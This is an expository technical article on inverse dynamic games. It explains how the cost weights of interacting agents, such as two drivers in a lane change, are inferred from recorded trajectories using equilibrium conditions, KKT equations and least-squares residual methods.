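# Inverse dynamic games: inferring the costs of strategic agents from their observed interactions

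## What an inverse dynamic game asks

An inverse dynamic game is the problem of using a record of how several agents interacted to infer what each of them wants. The agents may be drivers, pedestrians or robots, and their interaction is a game because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. An analyst assumes that each agent was minimising its own cost function, then looks for cost functions under which the recorded behaviour would be an equilibrium. The subject grew out of control engineering, and many of its examples involve traffic or people sharing control of a machine.

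*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) uses a highway lane change as its example. One driver comes up behind slower vehicles and must change lanes to maintain speed. A faster car is approaching in the next lane, and its driver also wants to maintain speed but will have to brake if the first car pulls out. If the first driver waits, that driver may be cautious, or may be bold but have correctly guessed that the other would not give way. Neither car's path alone reveals its driver's preferences, because each path depends on what both drivers want.

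### The parts of a game

The *state* of a game is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of both cars. An *action* is whatever an agent controls directly, such as acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent, or player, has a *cost function*, which assigns a number to the whole course of the game, and the player prefers lower numbers.

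A stripped-down lane change with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Driver 1 wants to move in ahead of driver 2, and the gap between them is 19 metres shorter than either would like. Let xₜ be the shortfall after t intervals of a few seconds each, so that x₀ = 19. In each of two intervals driver 1 opens the gap by aₜ metres by speeding up, and driver 2 opens it by bₜ metres by slowing down. The dynamics are

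xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − aₜ − bₜ,

and the costs are

J₁ = ½ [θ₁(x₁² + x₂²) + a₀² + a₁²],

J₂ = ½ [θ₂(x₁² + x₂²) + b₀² + b₁²].

The weight θ₁ measures how much driver 1 minds a tight gap compared with the effort of changing speed, and θ₂ does the same for driver 2. In this example, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2, so driver 2 minds a tight gap more.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can lower its own cost by changing its strategy alone. In symbols, Jᵢ(uᵢ\*, u₋ᵢ\*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative uᵢ, where u₋ᵢ\* denotes the other players' strategies. In the example, driver 1 opens 5 metres and then 1, while driver 2 opens 10 and then 2, so the shortfall drops from 19 to 4 to 1. Driver 1's cost is 21.5, and it would rise to 23 if driver 1 opened 4 or 6 metres in the first interval instead of 5, with everything else unchanged. Driver 2's cost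 is 69, and it would rise to 71.5 if driver 2 changed its first move by one metre either way.

If the second driver is instead indifferent, with θ₂ = 0, driver 1 opens 11.4 metres in the first interval because nobody else will, even though driver 1's preferences are the same as before. Different preferences can also produce the same action. A much more relaxed driver 1, with a weight of about 0.19, would open 5 metres against the indifferent driver, the same distance the original driver 1 opened against a helpful one.

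These figures are for an *open-loop equilibrium*, in which each player commits to a whole sequence of actions (here, both moves) given only the initial state. In a *feedback equilibrium*, each player chooses a policy, a rule that picks each action from the current state. The two can lead to different actions even when nothing unexpected happens. Under feedback, driver 1 knows that any shortfall left after the first interval will prompt driver 2 to open more in the second, so driver 1 can do a little less. A feedback equilibrium also remains an equilibrium when play restarts from a state off the expected path, which is generally not true of an open-loop equilibrium.

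The two drivers might also cooperate and minimise the sum of their costs, which is not a Nash equilibrium at all. With the same weights throughout, the outcomes are these:

| How the drivers decide | Driver 1 opens (m) | Driver 2 opens (m) | Final shortfall (m) | J₁ | J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop equilibrium | 5, then 1 | 10, then 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 69 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 4.75, then 1.06 | 10.03, then 2.11 | 1.06 | 21.3 | 71.4 |
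| Lowest total cost | 8.29, then 1.04 | 8.29, then 1.04 | 0.35 | 37.9 | 40.9 |

Cooperation lowers the total from 90.5 to about 79, but it leaves driver 1 worse off, and without a binding agreement driver 1 would do better by easing off. A game can have one Nash equilibrium, several, or none.

### The inverse problem

Computing the moves from the weights is the *forward game*. The inverse problem starts from the moves and asks for the weights.

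Peters and colleagues state it for imperfect data. The analyst knows the dynamics and has a family of cost functions Jᵢ(·; θᵢ), one for each value of the parameters θᵢ. There are observations y, and a measurement model p(y | x, u) gives the probability of those observations if the true states were x and the true actions u. The task is then to

choose θ, x and u to maximise p(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with costs θ.

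The states x and actions u must be inferred along with the costs, because a camera or laser scanner gives only a noisy and partial view of them. When the record is complete and exact, x and u are known, and the problem is only to find which θ make the record an equilibrium. In practice, methods replace the Nash equilibrium condition with first-order equations that any smooth equilibrium of this kind must satisfy.

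The parameters are usually weights on chosen *features*, quantities such as squared shortfall or squared effort that an analyst thinks the players may care about. These weights cause two problems. If all of a player's weights are zero, every action costs the same and any behaviour is an equilibrium. Doubling all of a player's weights also doesn't change what the player does. Molloy, Inga and colleagues, in *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, remove both problems by fixing one weight of each player at 1. The example does the same with the weight on effort, so each driver has only one unknown.

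Even then, the answer need not be unique. Inga Charaja's 2020 Karlsruhe dissertation, *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, therefore defines the problem as finding at least one set of cost functions that explains the trajectories. Similarly, *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) defines a solution as a game with the same equilibrium feedback laws as the observed one, whatever its cost matrices. (Linear-quadratic games have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, as in the lane-change example.) A solution in this sense reproduces the players' behavior, but its costs may differ from the ones the players actually had.

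### What the analyst decides beforehand

Molloy and colleagues assume that the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium for some parameters in the family, and they treat the choice of suitable dynamics and features as outside the scope of their paper. Inga Charaja does the same. This is a reasonable way to prove theorems, but it leaves much of the modelling to whoever applies them.

The analyst has to specify who the players are. Someone could treat driver 2 as a moving obstacle that opens 10 metres and then 2. In the open-loop example, this does not harm the estimate of driver 1's costs, because driver 1's best plan takes driver 2's moves as given anyway. But the model would give wrong predictions for a different driver 1. If the new driver were indifferent to the gap, driver 2 would open 13.8 metres in the first interval, while the obstacle model would still predict 10.

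The result also depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst penalizes the shortfall only at the end. Each driver would then spread the effort evenly over the two intervals, and no choice of weights could produce 5 metres followed by 1. An omission this large shows up as a poor fit, but distorted weights can mask a subtler one. Peters and colleagues note that neural networks could replace hand-picked features, but they use weighted features because the results are easier to interpret.

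The time horizon is easy to overlook. A driver an hour from home doesn't plan every lane change in advance, so a model needs a shorter window over which the players look ahead. Suppose that in the example the analyst sees only the first interval and takes it for the whole game. The record (5 metres, 10 metres, shortfall down to 4) fits a one-interval game perfectly, with weights of 1.25 and 2.5. The true weights are 1 and 2, so both estimates are a quarter too high, and the error can't be detected from that interval's data.

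The equilibrium concept is a claim about what the players knew and how they reasoned. Peters and colleagues choose the open-loop version because it is easier to compute and because they think it suits players who cannot gain information later, for instance because something blocks their view, or who do not take such gains into account. Drivers who watch each other closely look more like feedback players. In the example, the two equilibria differ by a quarter of a metre in driver 1's first move, so telling them apart would take good measurements. The two equilibria are also close in a two-player example of Inga Charaja's, where both players have the same cost function. Each player's cost is 0.655 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.667 in the feedback one, against 0.618 under cooperation.

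Finally, the analyst must specify what is observed. An exact log of states and actions is the easiest to work with, but noisy positions are more common. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2022) starts from the players' strategies, which are complete rules for acting in any state, and studies which costs would make those strategies a Nash equilibrium. Strategies contain far more information than one run of behaviour, but an outside observer rarely has them. In the example, if the analyst records only the shortfall (19, 4, 1) and not which driver opened the gap, the open-loop model fixes the sum of the two weights at 3 but does not constrain how that sum is split between the drivers.

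### From one controller to several players

The inverse problem was studied in optimal control before it was studied in games. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, started from a given optimal policy and recovered the criterion it optimizes in some simple cases. The field is usually traced to *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, in which Kalman (1964) asked for all the quadratic costs under which a given control law is optimal and answered the question for linear systems with a single control variable. Kalman assumed that the control law was known explicitly and that the system had only one agent.

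In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000) studied a similar question in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They set out to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, in models where an agent moves between states with given probabilities. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. In optimisation theory, Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, estimated an objective from optimal or nearly optimal choices, with applications such as inferring consumers' utility from their purchases. Their method looks for the objective under which the observed choices come closest to satisfying the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained optimum.

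The work above concerned one decision-maker. *Inverse problems in H-infinity control theory and linear-quadratic differential games* (Fujii and Khargonekar, 1988) applied Kalman's style of analysis to a differential game, meaning one in continuous time. General methods for several players appeared around 2017. Rothfuß, Inga and colleagues looked for the costs that least violate the first-order conditions of an open-loop equilibrium. Köpf and colleagues assumed that the feedback strategies of all players but one were known, which reduces the problem to Kalman's single-player one. Molloy and colleagues used Pontryagin's minimum principle, the continuous-time relative of the KKT conditions, and by 2020 they and the Karlsruhe group had found conditions under which the estimated parameters are unique. In December 2025, *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* still described the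 extension of inverse methods to several players with random disturbances as largely unexplored.

### Prediction, planning and explanation

An analyst who has estimated the players' costs can solve the forward game to predict what they will do next, including in situations absent from the record. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), a different paper from *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, tests how well such predictions hold in new settings. Costs learned under one set of dynamics carried over to sufficiently similar dynamics in experiments with real robots, and performance fell linearly as the dynamics and costs diverged from the originals.

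Robots that move among people must predict and plan at the same time. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, criticises the common practice of forecasting everyone else's motion first, sometimes by assuming constant velocity, and then planning the robot's path. Such a forecast leaves out how the robot's own moves affect the people around it. Optimising everyone's motion jointly includes this effect but gives all the agents one shared objective, so no agent ever nudges or blocks another. Peters instead has the robot solve a game over the next stretch of time and take both the forecast and its own plan from the same equilibrium. To solve the game, the robot needs the other agents' costs, which an inverse game supplies.

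The remaining use is explanation. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* names identifying the costs that explain human behaviour as a primary application of inverse methods, and Inga Charaja applied inverse games to 52 people who steered in pairs with coupled steering wheels. Explanation requires more accurate estimates than prediction does. The analyst who mistook the first interval for the whole game, and so estimated weights of 1.25 and 2.5, could apply the same one-interval model to the remaining 4 metres. The model would predict that driver 1 opens 1.05 metres and driver 2 opens 2.11, against true values of 1 and 2. That forecast may be good enough for a robot, but the estimate of how much driver 1 minds a tight gap is off by a quarter.

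## The equations that hold at a Nash equilibrium

Checking directly that strategies form a Nash equilibrium would mean comparing each player's strategy with infinitely many alternatives. But if a player can't lower its cost by changing its own actions, the slope of its cost with respect to those actions must be zero. Applying this condition to every player gives a finite list of equations, the joint KKT conditions. Both the forward and inverse games use these equations.

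The shortcut requires smooth functions, so Peters and colleagues assume that the dynamics and costs have second derivatives everywhere. This excludes systems whose motion changes abruptly on contact. Limits such as a minimum distance between cars would add inequalities to the equations, but the lane-change example has no such limits.

### One Lagrangian per player

In an open-loop equilibrium, driver 1 chooses a₀ and a₁ and takes driver 2's moves as given. The shortfalls x₁ and x₂ also appear in driver 1's cost, and they depend on the moves through the dynamics. Substituting the dynamics into the cost would work for two intervals, but the expression soon becomes unmanageable in a longer game. The usual approach treats the states as variables too, and attaches each step of the dynamics to the cost with a multiplier. The result is driver 1's *Lagrangian*:

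L₁ = ½ [θ₁(x₁² + x₂²) + a₀² + a₁²] + λ₁(x₀ − a₀ − b₀ − x₁) + λ₂(x₁ − a₁ − b₁ − x₂).

When the dynamics hold, the last two brackets are zero, so L₁ equals J₁. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are driver 1's *costates*. Each is the rate, per metre, at which driver 1's remaining cost would rise as the shortfall at that time increased.

The next step is to set the derivatives of L₁ to zero, starting with the states and working backwards:

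- For x₂: θ₁x₂ − λ₂ = 0, so λ₂ = θ₁x₂.
- For x₁: θ₁x₁ − λ₁ + λ₂ = 0, so λ₁ = θ₁x₁ + λ₂ = θ₁(x₁ + x₂).

This is the costate recursion. A metre of shortfall after the first interval costs driver 1 something at once, and it also carries over into the second interval, where it costs something again. The derivatives with respect to driver 1's own moves then give

a₀ = λ₁ and a₁ = λ₂.

Driver 1 should keep opening the gap until the effort of one more metre equals the future cost that the metre would save.

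Driver 2 has a Lagrangian of the same form, with costates μ₁ and μ₂. Both drivers face the same dynamics, but *Smooth Game Theory* (Fridovich-Keil, 2024) gives each player separate multipliers for them. In this example, a metre of shortfall adds twice as much to driver 2's cost as to driver 1's, so a single shared multiplier could not be correct for both drivers. Driver 2's conditions are b₀ = μ₁ = θ₂(x₁ + x₂) and b₁ = μ₂ = θ₂x₂.

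The equilibrium conditions do not require the derivative of L₁ with respect to driver 2's moves to be zero, because driver 1 does not control those moves. At the equilibrium, the derivative with respect to b₀ is −5, so for small changes, driver 1's cost would fall by about 5 for each extra metre driver 2 opened.

The moves now follow from the dynamics. Let S = θ₁ + θ₂. The second interval gives x₂ = x₁ − Sx₂, so x₁ = (1 + S)x₂. The first gives x₁ = x₀ − S(x₁ + x₂). Combining them,

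x₀ = (1 + 3S + S²)x₂.

With weights of 1 and 2, S is 3 and the bracket is 19. A starting shortfall of 19 metres therefore gives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, and the moves are those in the earlier table. Because the equations are linear, the states and moves scale in proportion to the starting shortfall. From a shortfall of 1 metre, the states would be 4/19 and 1/19, driver 1's moves 5/19 and 1/19, and driver 2's moves 10/19 and 2/19.

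### The whole system

The same steps work for any number of players and any smooth dynamics xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, uₜ), where uₜ collects everyone's actions at time t. For each player i, with costates λᵢₜ and actions uᵢₜ, the conditions are

λᵢₜ = ∂Jᵢ/∂xₜ + (∂fₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ λᵢₜ₊₁ (costate recursion),

0 = ∂Jᵢ/∂uᵢₜ + (∂fₜ/∂uᵢₜ)ᵀ λᵢₜ₊₁ (own actions),

xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, uₜ) (dynamics).

At the final time, the recursion has only its first term. The superscript ᵀ denotes the matrix transpose, which matters only when there are several states or actions. Some authors give the multipliers the opposite sign, which changes nothing else.

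Peters and colleagues move everything to one side and stack the three sets of equations into a single system,

G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0,

where the first two sets appear once for each player and the dynamics appear once. In the lane change, G has ten equations: two costate equations and two action equations for each driver, plus two for the dynamics. When the weights are known there are also ten unknowns, namely two shortfalls, four moves and four costates. With a full record of the shortfalls and moves, the unknowns are the costates and the weights instead.

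For the forward game, Peters and colleagues suggest Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with a linear approximation and solves that. A linear-quadratic game needs just one step because its equations are already linear. Bemporad's *NashOpt* presents a Python library that finds equilibria through the joint KKT conditions of all players and also supports inverse games.

In a linear-quadratic game the costates are also proportional to the state, and Fridovich-Keil computes the proportions by working backwards from the final time. In the example, driver 1's first costate is 1.25 times the shortfall x₁, and driver 2's is 2.5 times. The analyst in the earlier example inferred these same numbers after mistaking the first interval for the whole game, because in a one-interval game the costate is the weight times the shortfall. The analyst therefore mistook the cost of the unseen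 second interval for a stronger dislike of tight gaps.

### The same conditions in continuous time

In continuous time, the corresponding conditions are those of Pontryagin's minimum principle. *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods* (Karg, Kienzle and colleagues, 2024) states them for open-loop games. Each player has a *Hamiltonian*, Hᵢ = gᵢ + ψᵢᵀf, which adds the player's current cost, gᵢ, to the state's rate of change, f, weighted by the costate ψᵢ. At an equilibrium, the derivative of Hᵢ with respect to the player's own action is zero, the costate changes at the rate −∂Hᵢ/∂x, and its final value is the derivative of any cost on the final state with respect to that state.

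For a continuous lane change, let a and b be the rates at which the drivers open the gap, so that dx/dt = −a − b. Driver 1's cost is the integral of ½(θ₁x² + a²). The conditions are then

a = ψ₁, dψ₁/dt = −θ₁x, ψ₁(T) = 0.

At every moment, driver 1 opens the gap at a rate equal to θ₁ times the total shortfall still to come. The two-interval version has the same form, a₀ = θ₁(x₁ + x₂).

### When a solution is an equilibrium

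Every open-loop equilibrium of a smooth game without inequality constraints satisfies these equations. (KKT conditions are guaranteed to hold at an optimum only if the constraints meet a regularity condition, but the dynamics always meet it because each equation determines a new state.) A solution of the equations may not be an equilibrium, however, because they can also hold where a player's cost is at a local maximum instead of a minimum.

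Suppose driver 1 enjoys a tight gap, with θ₁ = −1, while driver 2 still has a weight of 2. The equations again have exactly one solution, in which driver 1 closes the gap by 11.4 metres and then by 3.8, and driver 2 opens it by 22.8 and then by 7.6. But driver 1 could lower its cost by half a unit by changing its first move by a metre in either direction. A bigger change would lower it further, without limit, so this game has no Nash equilibrium. An estimation method that checks only the equations could still return these weights.

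If each player's cost is a convex function of its own actions when the others' actions are fixed, every solution of the equations is a Nash equilibrium, because any level point is a global minimum for that player. In the lane change, driver 1's cost has second derivatives 2θ₁ + 1 for the first move and θ₁ + 1 for the second, and a mixed derivative of θ₁. The matrix of these derivatives is positive definite whenever θ₁ is above about −0.38, so non-negative weights make the cost convex. They also keep 1 + 3S + S² above zero, which means there is only one equilibrium.

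The necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium usually need extra assumptions to be sufficient. In continuous time, Karg and colleagues show that they are sufficient when the Hamiltonians and final costs are convex in the state and each player's effort has a positive quadratic cost. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) likewise gives necessary conditions, and further assumptions that make them sufficient, for games with no final time and with constraints that link the players.

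Realistic driving games are rarely convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of two such paths can hit it. Methods for these games generally find only a *local equilibrium*, in which no player can lower its cost by slightly changing its own strategy. A driver who merges behind a lorry may be at a local equilibrium even if merging ahead of it would cost less, because no series of small improvements leads from one manoeuvre to the other. Peters and colleagues look for local solutions because Nash equilibria are very hard to find in general. Local solutions also have an advantage for inverse games, because they require only that the recorded drivers chose better than the nearby alternatives.

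Even a local equilibrium requires more than the first-order equations. A sufficient test is that each player's cost curves upwards in every direction that the player can move, with the others held fixed. Some algorithms can end up at points that fail it. Fridovich-Keil gives an example in which player 1 chooses y, player 2 chooses z, and the costs are

J₁ = y² − 2yz, J₂ = −½z² + 2yz.

The only stationary point is y = z = 0. If both players repeatedly take small gradient descent steps on their own costs, they converge to it. But when y = 0, player 2's cost is −½z², which is at its maximum at z = 0, so any change in z would lower it.

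Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, examined how this affects solvers based on first-order conditions. They simulated highway merges with two to eight cars and tested the curvature of each player's problem separately. As the number of cars grew, a smaller share of the converged solutions passed the test. A correction that pushes the solver away from saddle points raised that share, though the solver then converged slightly less often. An analyst who has estimated costs from data can also run the curvature test. If it fails, the record has not been shown to be even a local equilibrium under those costs.

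### What changes in a feedback equilibrium

Because feedback players choose policies, the calculation starts with the last interval and must cover every state in which that interval might begin. For any shortfall x₁, the last interval is a one-step game with conditions a₁ = θ₁x₂ and b₁ = θ₂x₂. With weights of 1 and 2, these give x₂ = x₁/4 and the policies

a₁ = x₁/4, b₁ = x₁/2.

Driver 1 now plans the first interval knowing that driver 2 will open half of whatever shortfall is left. When driver 1 differentiates L₁ with respect to x₁, b₁ is no longer a constant. It rises by half a metre for each extra metre of x₁, and each metre that driver 2 opens is worth λ₂ to driver 1. The costate equation gains a term:

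λ₁ = θ₁x₁ + λ₂ − ½λ₂.

Driver 1's own second move also depends on x₁, but this adds nothing. That move is already optimal, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on driver 1's cost. Driver 2 makes the same calculation, expecting driver 1 to open a quarter of the shortfall:

μ₁ = θ₂x₁ + μ₂ − ¼μ₂.

The conditions on the drivers' own moves are still a₀ = λ₁ and b₀ = μ₁. Substituting the policies gives a₀ = 1.125x₁ and b₀ = 2.375x₁, so x₁ = 19/4.5, or about 4.22. The table splits each driver's first move into the parts of that driver's costate.

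| Equilibrium and driver | Shortfall left, x₁ | Cost in the first interval | Cost carried into the second | Reaction term | First move (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, driver 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | none | 5 |
| Open-loop, driver 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | none | 10 |
| Feedback, driver 1 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 1.06 | −0.53 | 4.75 |
| Feedback, driver 2 | 4.22 | 8.44 | 2.11 | −0.53 | 10.03 |

In the feedback solution, the shortfall falls from 1 to 0.222 and then to 0.056. Driver 1 opens 0.250 and then 0.056, and driver 2 opens 0.528 and then 0.111.

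Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, derive these conditions for general games, including games with constraints. Without constraints, and with πⱼ for player j's policy, the costate recursion becomes

λᵢₜ = ∂Jᵢ/∂xₜ + (∂fₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ λᵢₜ₊₁ + Σⱼ (∂πⱼ/∂xₜ)ᵀ [∂Jᵢ/∂uⱼₜ + (∂fₜ/∂uⱼₜ)ᵀ λᵢₜ₊₁],

where the sum runs over all players other than i. Each reaction term multiplies how strongly another player's action responds to the state by how much player i's cost depends on that action.

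### Why the two equilibria differ

An open-loop driver 1 takes driver 2's second move as fixed, while a feedback driver 1 expects driver 2 to make up half of any shortfall left after the first move, and so opens less. Driver 2 has the same incentive and eases off relative to the shortfall left, x₁, from 2.5 times x₁ to 2.375 times. But driver 1 eases off by a larger proportion. Because the shortfall grows and driver 2 minds it more than driver 1 does, driver 2 ends up opening slightly more than in the open-loop case.

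The open-loop and feedback solutions differ because in the feedback solution each driver anticipates the other's reactions. Suppose the drivers solve the open-loop game, make their first moves, look at the gap and solve the game again. They still begin with 5 and 10 metres, because neither expected the other to react to the gap. Such replanning is common in robotics, but *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the two solutions' trajectories were far apart despite repeated replanning.

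The distinction between feedback and open-loop equilibria doesn't matter when the reaction term is zero. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the well-known result that, in a linear-quadratic game between two players with exactly opposed costs, the feedback and open-loop equilibria produce the same trajectory if they are unique. In such a game, the bracket in player 1's reaction term is player 2's stationarity condition with its sign reversed, so it equals zero. It is also zero if the players share the same cost. Anticipating a reaction changes a player's behaviour only when the other player's best action is neither the best nor the worst for the player anticipating it.

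Chiu and colleagues give an upper bound on the gap between the equilibria for a class of linear-quadratic games in which each agent's actions affect only its own state. The bound depends on how strongly the other agents' states affect each agent's cost. A modeller could use it to decide whether a feedback equilibrium is worth the extra computation.

At the other extreme, a player can act solely to influence how the other player reacts. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which player 1 wants player 2 to go to a particular point, while player 2 wants to catch player 1. Player 1's cost depends only on player 2's position and on player 1's own effort. In the open-loop equilibrium, player 1 stands still, because moving takes effort and can't alter a plan that player 2 has already fixed. In the feedback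 equilibrium, player 1 moves in order to lead player 2 to the point. An analyst who assumed open-loop play could not explain player 1's movement with the true costs.

Because of the bracket, the feedback conditions also retain a player's cost for another player's effort, as Fridovich-Keil points out for linear-quadratic games. This cost drops out of the open-loop conditions because the player never differentiates with respect to the other's actions. Suppose driver 1 wants to avoid making driver 2 brake, and so adds ½(b₀² + b₁²) to J₁. In the feedback equilibrium, driver 1's first move rises from 4.75 to 5.5 metres and driver 2's falls from 10.03 to 9.5. The open-loop equilibrium doesn't change, so the added term could be inferred only from a record of feedback play.

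The two kinds of equilibrium also differ when something unexpected happens. Suppose a slow response leaves a shortfall of 8 metres after the first interval instead of 4. Under the open-loop plans, the drivers would still open 1 metre and 2 metres, although driver 2 would do better to open about 4.7. The feedback policies prescribe 2 and 4 metres, which is an equilibrium of the remaining game. In *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* (2026), the property that feedback policies remain an equilibrium after such a deviation, usually called strong time consistency, follows from the definition of a feedback equilibrium.

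The open-loop plans would still be a Nash equilibrium if the drivers could watch the gap, because a driver gains nothing by watching it when the other driver's moves are fixed. Fridovich-Keil therefore distinguishes a Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies from a feedback Nash equilibrium, which must also be strongly time consistent.

### The cost of including reactions

Finding an open-loop equilibrium requires solving a set of coupled optimisation problems, one per player, while finding a feedback equilibrium requires solving a sequence of nested equilibrium problems, one per time step. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats these as the two extremes of a wider family of games that differ in who observes what and when.

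The nesting causes little difficulty in a linear-quadratic game. The policies are linear, so their slopes, such as the ½ and ¼ above, do not depend on the state, and a backward pass through matrix equations finds them all. Laine and colleagues show that if the costs are also convex, any solution of the feedback conditions is a feedback equilibrium.

Nonlinear games are much harder. The conditions at one step contain the slopes of the policies at later steps. Computing one of those slopes requires second derivatives of the policies after it, which require third derivatives of the policies after those. At the first step of a game with T steps, the calculation involves derivatives of order T, which means order 40 for the highway example in Li and colleagues.

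Laine and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the higher derivatives of later policies, and they call the result a quasi-Nash equilibrium. The approximation is exact when the costs are convex and the dynamics and constraints are linear. Otherwise, they expect the quasi-Nash trajectory to differ considerably from the true feedback equilibrium, though they consider it the closest approximation that is feasible to compute. Three years later, Fridovich-Keil wrote that the approximation seemed good enough for practical use, but that a firm theoretical bound on its error was still an open problem.

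## Solving for the costs when states and actions are fully recorded

The KKT conditions of an open-loop game are much easier to solve for the weights when the record is complete. Driver 1's condition λ₂ = θ₁x₂ multiplies a weight by a state. Peters and colleagues point out that when both are unknown, the estimation problem is nonconvex even in a small linear-quadratic game, so a solver can return a suboptimal answer. Once x₂ = 1 is known from the record, the condition simplifies to λ₂ = θ₁.

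### From a recorded trajectory to linear equations

The simplification requires costs that are linear in their parameters. Write player i's cost as Jᵢ = θᵢᵀφᵢ(x, u), where φᵢ lists the player's features, each summed over the whole game. The costate and action conditions become

(∂φᵢ/∂xₜ)ᵀ θᵢ − λᵢₜ + (∂fₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ λᵢₜ₊₁ = 0,

(∂φᵢ/∂uᵢₜ)ᵀ θᵢ + (∂fₜ/∂uᵢₜ)ᵀ λᵢₜ₊₁ = 0.

The analyst can evaluate every derivative at the recorded trajectory, which leaves only θᵢ and λᵢ unknown. Both enter the equations linearly, even if the features and dynamics are nonlinear. In the driving simulations of Peters and colleagues, one feature is the logarithm of the squared distance between two cars, but its slope at a recorded pair of positions is a known number.

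The *residual method* keeps the trajectory fixed at its recorded values and searches for the weights and costates that come closest to satisfying these equations.

### One problem per player

The only unknowns in player i's equations are player i's own weights and costates. The other players enter only through the recorded states and actions, so the inverse game splits into a separate problem for each player. Awasthi (2019), in *Forward and Inverse Methods in Optimal Control and Dynamic Game Theory*, showed that this split also works for games with constraints, where each player's problem is an ordinary single-agent inverse problem.

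With T intervals, n state variables, mᵢ actions and kᵢ weights, player i has (n + mᵢ)T equations in kᵢ + nT unknowns. The costate recursion expresses every costate as a linear function of the weights. Substituting it into the action conditions removes the costates and leaves mᵢT equations in kᵢ weights. In the lane change, that means two equations in one unknown for each driver:

- Driver 1: 5 = θ₁(4 + 1) and 1 = θ₁ · 1.
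- Driver 2: 10 = θ₂(4 + 1) and 2 = θ₂ · 1.

Both of driver 1's equations give θ₁ = 1, and both of driver 2's give θ₂ = 2. With more features there may be several solutions, so the analyst also has to check whether the solution is unique.

The problems separate, even though each driver's behaviour depends on what both drivers want, because the recorded shortfalls already include the effect of whatever the other driver did. If driver 2 is indifferent, driver 1 opens 11.4 metres and then 3.8, and the shortfall goes from 19 to 7.6 to 3.8. Driver 1's first equation is then 11.4 = θ₁(7.6 + 3.8), which again gives a weight of 1.

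This is why treating driver 2 as a moving obstacle, as in the earlier example, did not harm the estimate of driver 1's weight.

### Least squares and the all-zero solution

Real records rarely satisfy all the equations at once. If Mᵢ is the matrix of known coefficients in player i's equations, the residual method solves

minimise ‖Mᵢ(θᵢ, λᵢ)‖² over θᵢ and λᵢ,

where the double bars denote the length of the vector of violations. This is a least-squares problem, as in fitting a line to points. In the lane change, let s₀ = x₁ + x₂ and s₁ = x₂ be the total shortfall still to come at each move. After eliminating the costates, driver 1's estimate is

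θ̂₁ = (a₀s₀ + a₁s₁) / (s₀² + s₁²).

The exact record gives (5 · 5 + 1 · 1)/(25 + 1) = 1.

Setting every weight and costate to zero satisfies the equations for any record. Fixing one weight of each player at 1, as in the lane change, excludes this solution, and Molloy and colleagues note that fixing the length of the weight vector also works. Peters and colleagues keep every weight above a small positive number and make the weights sum to 1. With exact data, these choices change only the scale of the answer, but with noisy data they can also change the ratios between the weights.

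### The continuous-time quadratic program

In continuous time, the costate ψᵢ is a function of time, so a direct search would involve infinitely many unknowns. The quantity to minimise, which Karg and colleagues call the *residual error*, is

∫₀ᵀ ( ‖∂Hᵢ/∂uᵢ‖² + ‖dψᵢ/dt + ∂Hᵢ/∂x‖² ) dt.

The first term measures how far the player's actions violate their optimality condition, and the second measures how far the costate violates its own equation.

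The way around the infinite search is to treat the estimation as a control problem. Let z = (θᵢ, ψᵢ) be its state and v = dψᵢ/dt its control. The weights are constant, so dz/dt = Bv, where B is a block of zeros above an identity matrix. With the recorded trajectory filled in, the integrand is quadratic in z and v, which makes this a standard linear-quadratic control problem. For a given starting value α = (θᵢ, ψᵢ(0)), the smallest achievable residual is αᵀP(0)α. The matrix P comes from a *Riccati equation*, which the analyst solves backwards from the end of the record:

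dP/dt = (PB + N)(PB + N)ᵀ − FᵀF, with P(T) = 0.

Here F(t) holds the derivatives of the features and dynamics with respect to the state and to the player's own actions, and N(t) is the transpose of the rows of F that concern the state. What remains is a small quadratic program:

minimise αᵀP(0)α, subject to the first weight being 1.

For driver 1 in the continuous lane change, α has three entries: the weight on effort, the weight on the gap and the initial costate. Let P̄ be P(0) without its first row and column, and let p̄ be the first column of P(0) without its top entry. If P̄ is invertible, setting the derivatives to zero gives −P̄⁻¹p̄ for the last two entries of α.

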